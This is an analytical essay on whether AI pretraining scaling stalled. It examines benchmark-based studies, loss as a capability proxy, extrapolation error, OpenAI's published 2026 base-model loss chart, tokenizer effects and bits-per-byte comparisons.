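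Researchers fitted a boundary on benchmark scores that about 2 per cent of models from one period exceeded, then checked whether the same share of models from the next period exceeded it. The four periods ran from mid-2022 to March 2025. On four of the six benchmarks (MMLU-Pro, GPQA and two sets of reasoning problems), the boundary barely moved, and the share of models below it stayed within two percentage points of the target. On MATH Level 5, however, newer models kept exceeding the old boundary, and on a test of following instructions the boundary shifted by a smaller amount early on.

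A separate calculation by model size shows that gains differed widely between benchmarks. For models with 13 billion parameters, the estimated boundary on MATH Level 5 rose from 3 to 94 per cent between the start and end of the data. On MMLU-Pro it rose from 15 to 52 per cent, and larger models kept a clear lead. Better post-training can't account for all of these gains, because developers also pretrained small models on more text over time.

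The stable boundary on GPQA seems to contradict Epoch AI's estimate that, on the hardest part of that test, reasoning training helped about as much as multiplying pretraining compute by nine. The study's scoring method probably explains much of the difference. The study followed the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that grades the four stable benchmarks by the probabilities a model assigns to the answer options, so the model doesn't write out its reasoning. Models do write out their reasoning on MATH Level 5, where the boundary moved.

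Base models already scored close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro but far below it in mathematics, so the results mainly support the view that knowledge depends on pretraining. A company that stopped enlarging its base models could still improve quickly in mathematics, but its gains in knowledge would slow.

This isn't a controlled experiment, because the models differ in data and design, and the boundary can rise simply because more people have post-trained a popular base model. The researchers chose the top 2 per cent over the single best score because some models have suspiciously high scores. One, whose name includes the word "Benchmaxx", scored 83 per cent on a reasoning benchmark, while the next-best model built on the same one-billion-parameter base scored 36 per cent.

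The study comes closer to the frontier than the others. The largest base models that appear often in its data are the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 models, which took about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, nearly a third of GPT-4's compute. The researchers also looked at a smaller set of leading models, many of them closed. Scores on GPQA Diamond rose clearly with compute, but scores on MATH Level 5 and a mock AIME did not. The compute figures for closed models are outside estimates, so even the GPQA trend is only suggestive.

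The result also depends on the choice of benchmarks. On an older version of the leaderboard, by the third period, extra compute raised scores little or not at all on every test except MMLU. Zhang and colleagues suspect that those tests were too old or that their questions had leaked into training data.

### Loss as a substitute for test scores

Researchers can avoid unreliable benchmarks by measuring only loss, if loss is a good enough indicator of what a model can do. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue in *Small-Scale Experiments* that it is, as long as the pretraining text stays the same. Two models with equal loss should then have similar capabilities, even if they differ in size or architecture.

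The evidence comes mainly from an earlier study. The 2026 paper adds only an illustration, which compares two versions of the Transformer that place their normalisation layers differently. These layers keep the numbers inside the network in a steady range. On several easy tests, models from both versions lay on the same curve of accuracy against loss.

If this holds for large models, a company that keeps its training text fixed and sees the loss fall as predicted can expect better capabilities, even if it can't tell which ones will improve. But companies change their text from one model to the next, and the correspondence between loss and capabilities then no longer holds. The 2026 experiment that swapped each year's recipes and text found that better text accounted for more of the progress than better model designs did. The correspondence also concerns base models, and EvoLM's falling scores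 on some tests after extra pretraining suggest that a better base model doesn't always remain better after post-training.

Predicting individual test scores is harder. Lourie and colleagues cite an earlier finding that as few as 39 per cent of tasks scale reliably. On others, scores jump suddenly, fall as models grow, or fall and then recover. The Apple team disputes the view that benchmark scaling is unreliable, but it studied 12 popular tests and left out of its fits any run that scored within five points of guessing. It also found that forecasts became reliable only above an amount of compute that differed by task. Both findings can be true, because scores on well-chosen tests rise smoothly once models do clearly better than guessing, while scores on many other tasks don't.

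GPT-4.5's uneven results, with large gains in factual recall and small ones in coding, are therefore not unusual for a larger model. A disappointing score on one or two tests is weak evidence of how a model performs on average across many tests.

### From small runs to 10²⁶ FLOP

Small experiments can also make scaling appear to fail. Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on models with up to 268 million. They varied the hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate that developers choose before a run. When they tried only four combinations at each size, they saw no scaling law. With 64, the law was clear but imprecise, and they needed 256 to predict the larger models' performance accurately.

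Larger models were less sensitive to the choice of training settings. The share of randomly chosen settings that came close to the best possible loss rose from 7.9 per cent at 4 million parameters to 28.1 per cent at 134 million. This is reassuring for companies, which can't afford to repeat a huge run with hundreds of different settings.

Even well-tuned small runs provide little evidence about much larger ones. The researchers fitted the law to several different samples of 128 runs. The curves agreed near the data but diverged further out, because the estimates of the irreducible loss varied widely. In their comparison of the two Transformer versions, the fitted curves predicted that the version that performed worse in the experiments would eventually overtake the other, but only if each version had its own irreducible loss rather than a shared value.

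The re-fitted Chinchilla formula has the same problem. At 10²⁶ FLOP, the uncertainty about its floor is nearly half as large as the reducible loss it predicts, so someone using only that formula couldn't tell a moderate scaling failure from a small error in the floor.

The table compares the distance to 10²⁶ FLOP with the longest forecast each group checked. The figures for the smallest models assume 20 tokens per parameter.

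| Evidence | Largest run used (FLOP) | Distance to 10²⁶ | Longest forecast checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned models of up to 268 million parameters | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 12 million times | About 60 times |
| EvoLM's models with extra text | 7.7 × 10²¹ | 13,000 times | None |
| Meta's small runs for Llama 3.1 405B | 10²² | 10,000 times | 3,800 times |
| OpenAI's small runs for GPT-4's coding score | 2 × 10²² | 5,000 times | 1,000 times |
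| Apple's runs | 3.8 × 10²² | 2,700 times | 6.7 times |
| Post-trained open-weight models | 6 × 10²⁴ | 16 times | None beyond the range of the data |

The Apple team would need about four more extrapolations as large as the one it tested to get from its largest run to 10²⁶ FLOP. Errors could build up with each one, and nobody has shown that the team's formula holds at that scale. Meta and OpenAI made forecasts across far larger increases in compute, but each forecast covered a single benchmark, and companies have little reason to publish forecasts that failed.

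A company planning a run of 10²⁶ FLOP can extrapolate less far if it first trains models of intermediate size. One run of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about $14 million at $2 per chip-hour and 40 per cent utilisation, which OpenAI can afford but most university groups cannot. Outsiders can instead use released models, as Chow did when he extended the Llama 3 curve less than sevenfold to reach GPT-4.5, but they cannot control how those models were post-trained.

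Small runs also can't reproduce some suspected causes of a plateau. Faults in hardware and number formats often appear only when thousands of chips work together. A shortage of text can't occur at this scale either, because Apple's largest run used about a fortieth of the 15 trillion tokens that Meta found for Llama 3.

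## OpenAI's loss figures for its base models, published in November 2026

Throughout the dispute, outsiders did not have loss figures for the large base models. In November 2026, OpenAI published them for 13 of its models, in a chart that runs from GPT-3.5 in 2022 to GPT-6.2 Astra and an unreleased internal model. Apart from GPT-4.5, the loss changed little between GPT-4 and the end of 2025, and then it fell steeply.

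Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the figures in support of a proposal. He wants developers to agree not to train models below certain levels of loss until researchers can monitor such models better. His proposal depends on loss being a good measure of a model's intelligence, so his remarks on that point are partly advocacy. But he acknowledges that the figures help competitors, and a company trying to impress would be very unlikely to reveal nearly three years of flat loss.

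### Predicting OpenAI's own code

Every model has to predict the same text, a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's code that the company kept out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The text of OpenAI's post gives approximate losses for only a few models. GPT-4.5, GPT-5.2 and the other models from the disputed years appear only as points on the chart. The table lists the values given in the text and one that Microsoft later reported for its own model on the same test.

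| Model | Loss per token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 | 0.819 | 2.3 |
| OpenAI model that began solving open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 2.1 |
| Range where OpenAI expects further new abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 |

OpenAI doesn't name the model with a loss of 0.76, which is presumably GPT-6.2 Astra or the internal model. All these losses are far below Chinchilla's 1.97, mainly because code is more predictable than general text.

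Small differences in loss per token add up over a passage. The loss falls by 0.15 per token from GPT-4 to the model at 0.76, or by 15 over 100 tokens, so the later model gives a typical 100-token stretch of the code a probability about three million times higher (*e* to the power of 15).

Pachocki links particular losses to particular abilities. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, GPT-4 could use a chain of thought productively, and models with a loss below 0.8 became very strong in cybersecurity and mathematics. He stresses that nobody could have predicted which ability would appear at which loss. Zvi Mowshowitz, who discussed the figures in his newsletter thezvi, doubts that the lower loss necessarily caused the leap in mathematics, since nearly everything about the models was improving at the same time.

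### Two readings of the chart

Raschka took the chart as confirmation that pretraining "is not plateauing". He thought it had merely become boring, while reinforcement learning got most of the attention. Mowshowitz saw little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. He concluded that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, except for GPT-4.5, which was larger.

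Raschka and Mowshowitz are mostly describing different parts of the chart. Raschka's claim fits the whole series, which ends far below where it began, while Mowshowitz was writing about the middle. Researchers at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, fitted two connected straight lines to the points, leaving out the internal model (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). Their fit supports both claims, with the loss falling by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

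Even the slower line may overstate progress after GPT-4. It falls by about 0.07 from late 2022 to February 2026, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, released only months apart, differ by 0.08, so much of the line's slope may come from its first model.

Benchmark scores rose sharply during the same period. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* reports that GPT-4 Turbo solved 2.8 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified and GPT-5 solved 65 per cent. Epoch AI also found large gains from GPT-4 to GPT-5 on the tests that mattered at the time. Post-training, longer thinking and better coding tools can explain the contrast with the loss figures. A difference in subject matter can't, because both the loss and SWE-bench Verified involve code.

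### The fall in loss for ten times the compute

The chart plots loss against dates, but a scaling law relates loss to compute. A date axis can make ordinary scaling look erratic. If a company releases a very large model and then a smaller one, the loss goes up, as it did after GPT-4.5, even if both models match the formula exactly. OpenAI published no compute figures with the chart, so outsiders have to add their own estimates. The fall for each tenfold increase is:

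fall per tenfold = fall in loss ÷ log₁₀(compute ratio)

The loss fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Erdil put the compute ratio at about ten, which gives a fall of 0.08 per tenfold increase in compute. OpenAI has never disclosed GPT-3.5's compute, and the true ratio could plausibly be from 5 to 20. The published losses are also rounded, so the actual fall could be from 0.07 to 0.09. With both uncertainties included, the fall per tenfold increase is between about 0.05 and 0.13.

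GPT-4.5 used 6 to 27 times as much compute as GPT-4, with a midpoint of 12, but its loss is less certain. Mowshowitz reads GPT-4.5's loss as about the same as that of GPT-5.5, a much later model. Microsoft describes its own model's loss of 0.819 as similar to that of GPT-5.6 Sol, the next in the series after GPT-5.5. If the loss did not rise from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6, GPT-4.5's loss is between about 0.82 and GPT-4's 0.91. The table shows what different values in that range would imply.

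| Assumed loss of GPT-4.5 | Fall per tenfold, if 6 times GPT-4's compute | If 12 times | If 27 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.89 | 0.026 | 0.019 | 0.014 |
| 0.87 | 0.051 | 0.037 | 0.028 |
| 0.85 | 0.077 | 0.056 | 0.042 |
| 0.83 | 0.103 | 0.074 | 0.056 |

A scaling law predicts a somewhat smaller fall than in the previous step, because each tenfold increase removes a fixed share of the remaining reducible loss. How much smaller depends on the irreducible loss, which is unknown for this text. If the irreducible loss is 0.6, the reducible loss fell from 0.39 for GPT-3.5 to 0.31 for GPT-4, a reduction of 21 per cent, and the next tenfold increase should lower the loss by 0.064. If it is 0.3, the reduction was only 12 per cent, and the next fall should be 0.071. Uncertainty about the irreducible loss changes the prediction little because it affects both steps.

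With 12 times GPT-4's compute, GPT-4.5 should therefore have reached a loss of about 0.84, which is towards the low end of its possible range. If its loss was actually 0.87, the improvement over GPT-4 was little more than half of what was expected, although an error in either model's compute figure could account for much of the shortfall. The comparison doesn't show that the scaling law failed, but it doesn't confirm OpenAI's claim that the model performed as projected either.

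Training methods improved at both steps, so effective compute grew by more than raw compute. If OpenAI's claim of a more than tenfold gain in computational efficiency is right, GPT-4.5 had around 120 times GPT-4's effective compute, which would halve every figure in the middle column. Dividing by effective compute would also lower the figure for the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, by an unknown amount.

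The Chinchilla formula predicts losses on this test poorly. It predicts that ten times the compute removes about a third of the reducible loss. If the fall of 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was a third of the reducible loss, the lowest possible loss would be about 0.75. The model at 0.76 would then have almost no room to improve, yet OpenAI expects its models to reach 0.68. The formula describes loss on DeepMind's general text, and loss on OpenAI's code may shrink at a different rate.

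### Can a pause in compute growth explain the flat years?

On the whole, the loss followed compute, so a pause in compute growth is a good explanation for why the loss didn't repeat its earlier drop. GPT-4o probably used between half and two and a half times GPT-4's compute, and GPT-5 very likely used less than GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 is the only one that clearly used much more compute, and Mowshowitz exempts it from his verdict.

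But it doesn't explain why the loss barely fell. Training methods kept improving in those years, which should have lowered the loss even with constant compute. GPT-5.2 came out 2.75 years after GPT-4. If algorithmic efficiency doubled each year, the same compute would have been worth 6.7 times as much by then, or 45 times as much if efficiency quadrupled each year. If the loss falls by 0.05 to 0.08 for each tenfold increase in effective compute, these gains should have lowered it by roughly 0.04 to 0.13.

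One explanation is that OpenAI used the better methods to make its models cheaper. GPT-4o had perhaps an eighth of GPT-4's parameters, so matching GPT-4's loss with it would have been a considerable achievement in pretraining, but the chart would show no progress. Training a small model on a very large amount of text wastes some compute, about 40 per cent for Llama 3's 70-billion-parameter model by the re-fitted Chinchilla formula. That much waste would raise the loss on OpenAI's test by only about 0.02, so this explanation depends mostly on the smaller models also having used less training compute than GPT-4.

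The estimates of algorithmic progress may also be too high for this purpose. Most come from benchmark scores, which include gains from post-training and from training on text that resembles the benchmarks. For example, filtering web pages for educational material can help a model answer science questions without helping it predict OpenAI's code. A third possibility is that the loss did improve, but the way OpenAI counted tokens hid the gain.

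### A small test made of code

A developer can lower a model's loss on code by training it on more code, and Raschka notes that companies still adjust the share of code in their training text. A model trained on more code might do better on OpenAI's test while getting worse at history or French. OpenAI similarly warns that code is a poor proxy for the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of their training data. It chose the test anyway because its own researchers rely on it most. Low loss also doesn't guarantee true answers, as Google DeepMind researchers note in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

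A changing mix of text could skew the comparison in either direction. If GPT-4 had much more code in its training text than GPT-3.5, the drop of 0.08 overstates the benefit of compute. If OpenAI raised the share of code again for its 2026 models, part of the recent fall comes from a gain on code alone.

According to Mowshowitz, Toby Ord worries that the shape of the chart is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, and he notes that OpenAI admits it has little held-out data. Chance alone is unlikely to have produced the steep fall, because all the models predict the same text. An unusually difficult file raises every model's loss, which cancels much of the error in comparisons between models.

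A rough calculation shows how much error might remain. Suppose the difference between two models' losses varies from token to token with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the test has 100,000 tokens. The error in the average difference is:

0.5 ÷ √100,000 ≈ 0.0016

Tokens in the same file are not independent, so the real error would be larger. Even if the 100,000 tokens were equivalent to only 1,000 independent ones, the error would be 0.016. That is far too small to explain a fall of 0.15, but large enough to make the comparison between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 uncertain.

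A systematic error would be more serious. If the snapshot is recent, for example, its code would use libraries and conventions that didn't exist when OpenAI collected GPT-4's training text. Later models would have an advantage because their training text was newer, and progress might seem to speed up as that text caught up with the date of the snapshot. The code could also resemble newer models' training text for other reasons, such as programmers writing more of it with AI. These effects could exaggerate the fall in 2026, but they can't explain the flat years, because they would have made later models look better in those years too.

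### When the tokens change

A tokenizer is the program that cuts text into tokens before a model processes it. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI used one called cl100k, which has a vocabulary of roughly 100,000 tokens. With GPT-4o, it switched to o200k, which has roughly 200,000. A larger vocabulary can include longer pieces of text, so the same file may take fewer tokens. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI's chart doesn't correct for the switch.

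This matters because the published loss is an average per token. A longer token contains more text to predict, so it is harder to guess. Suppose the test is one million tokens long with the old tokenizer, and a model has a loss of 0.91 per token. Its total loss is 910,000. With 5 per cent fewer tokens, an equally good model has the same total loss spread over only 950,000 tokens:

910,000 ÷ 950,000 ≈ 0.958

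The reported loss has gone up by 5.3 per cent, although the model is no worse at predicting the code. If a new model instead reports 0.91, the same as the old one, its total loss is 864,500, or about 0.865 in the old units. An improvement of nearly 0.05, more than half of the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, would not appear on the chart. The table repeats the calculation for other hypothetical reductions.

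| Reduction in tokens | Reported loss of a model as good as GPT-4 | Gain hidden if a new model reports 0.91 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.910 | 0 |
| 2% | 0.929 | 0.018 |
| 5% | 0.958 | 0.046 |
| 10% | 1.011 | 0.091 |

Nobody outside OpenAI has shown that the chart has this fault. OpenAI may have converted the older models' losses to the new units, and the switch may have shortened code very little if most of the new vocabulary went to languages other than English. But if the losses are uncorrected, the error affects the comparisons that matter most here, those between GPT-4 and later models. Correcting it would also improve GPT-4.5's result. If the switch cut the number of tokens by 5 per cent, a reported loss of 0.87 would be about 0.83 in GPT-4's units, which would put the model on trend.

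The tokenizer switch can't have caused the acceleration in 2026, because it happened two years earlier. It also wouldn't affect comparisons among models that share the newer tokenizer, such as GPT-4o and GPT-5.2.

### Bits per byte, and Microsoft's result

Researchers can avoid the problem by dividing the total loss by the length of the text in bytes instead of tokens. A byte is the computer's unit for storing text, and in ordinary code it usually holds one character. The number of bytes stays the same however a tokenizer cuts the file. By convention, researchers also convert the loss from natural logarithms to bits, which means dividing by 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2):

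bits per byte = total loss ÷ (0.693 × bytes)

If the million-token test is four million bytes long, GPT-4's total loss of 910,000 comes to 0.328 bits per byte with either tokenizer. The hypothetical new model, with a total loss of 864,500, gets 0.312, so its improvement is visible. OpenAI could settle the question about its chart by publishing the series in bits per byte.

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, recommended bits per byte for future comparisons between companies, in a statement that Mowshowitz quotes. Microsoft didn't need that measure for its own first disclosure because the company had access to OpenAI's test set and used the same tokenizer. It reported a directly comparable loss of 0.819 for the base version of MAI-2.

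MAI-2 came close to GPT-5.6 Sol, which makes some kinds of artefact less likely. If OpenAI's recent models did well only because their training text resembled the company's own code, an outside model would probably have done much worse. This evidence isn't decisive, because Microsoft had long worked closely with OpenAI and could have tuned its training to a test it already had. MAI-2 does show that a second company could reach a loss well below GPT-4's, but the statement gives no figure for the compute used.

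Bits per byte wouldn't be enough to make all companies' losses comparable, because they would still need a test text that none of them had trained on or could favour. Suleyman called Microsoft's access to OpenAI's test set a special case and said that the industry would need different test sets.

### What lowered the loss in 2026

Unless the measurement is badly wrong, OpenAI's models were still well above the irreducible loss at 0.91, since a model reached 0.76 in 2026. Being close to that limit therefore can't explain the flat years.

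OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute. It says AI's help with the research played a smaller role, but contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. It doesn't say how much of the acceleration came from compute and how much from research, so readers can't tell whether adding compute was again improving models as it had before.

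A delayed increase in compute could account for a large part of the 0.15 drop in loss between GPT-4 and the model at 0.76. Suppose OpenAI had gone from GPT-4's compute to 10²⁷ FLOP, a 48-fold increase. If the loss falls by 0.08 with each tenfold increase in compute, it would have fallen by 0.13. If it falls by 0.05, it would have fallen by 0.08, and the rest of the drop would have to come from better methods. OpenAI probably had enough chips for such a run by the end of 2025, when it would have used about a fifth of the company's chips for 90 days. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI did one.

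OpenAI could not sustain this pace for long just by adding chips. If loss falls by 0.08 for each tenfold increase in compute, a fall of 0.156 a year would require multiplying compute by about 90 every year. OpenAI's stock of chips grew less than fivefold in 2025. Unless better methods make up the difference, the decline in loss has to slow once the company has caught up with the runs it postponed.

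Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic introduced in the first half of 2026, is the best-known example of a larger model from another company. It cost about five times as much to use as Anthropic's previous top model, which suggests that it was several times larger, although prices also depend on chip scarcity and what customers will pay. Some observers have put its training compute at 10²⁷ FLOP, but this is speculation. Mythos was unusually strong at programming tasks that require many steps, which reinforcement learning improves a great deal. Its success therefore fits the view that larger base models became worthwhile again once companies knew how to post-train them, but it can't show how much the larger base model contributed.

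Its place in the trend is also unclear. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic's public models alone could suggest a single jump at Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after. A large, one-time increase in model size would produce such a jump. But the unreleased models that METR examined at Anthropic show progress continuing at a faster rate. METR estimated that the company's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's work on research probably caused most of the acceleration.

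Automation thus plays a much larger role in METR's explanation for Anthropic than in OpenAI's explanation for its own models. The two explanations don't directly contradict each other, because METR was measuring capabilities, which include the effects of post-training, while OpenAI was explaining a fall in pretraining loss. Anthropic had not published a comparable series of losses. Mowshowitz suggested that securities rules might prevent it from doing so until 14 December, when the quiet period after its stock-market listing was due to end.
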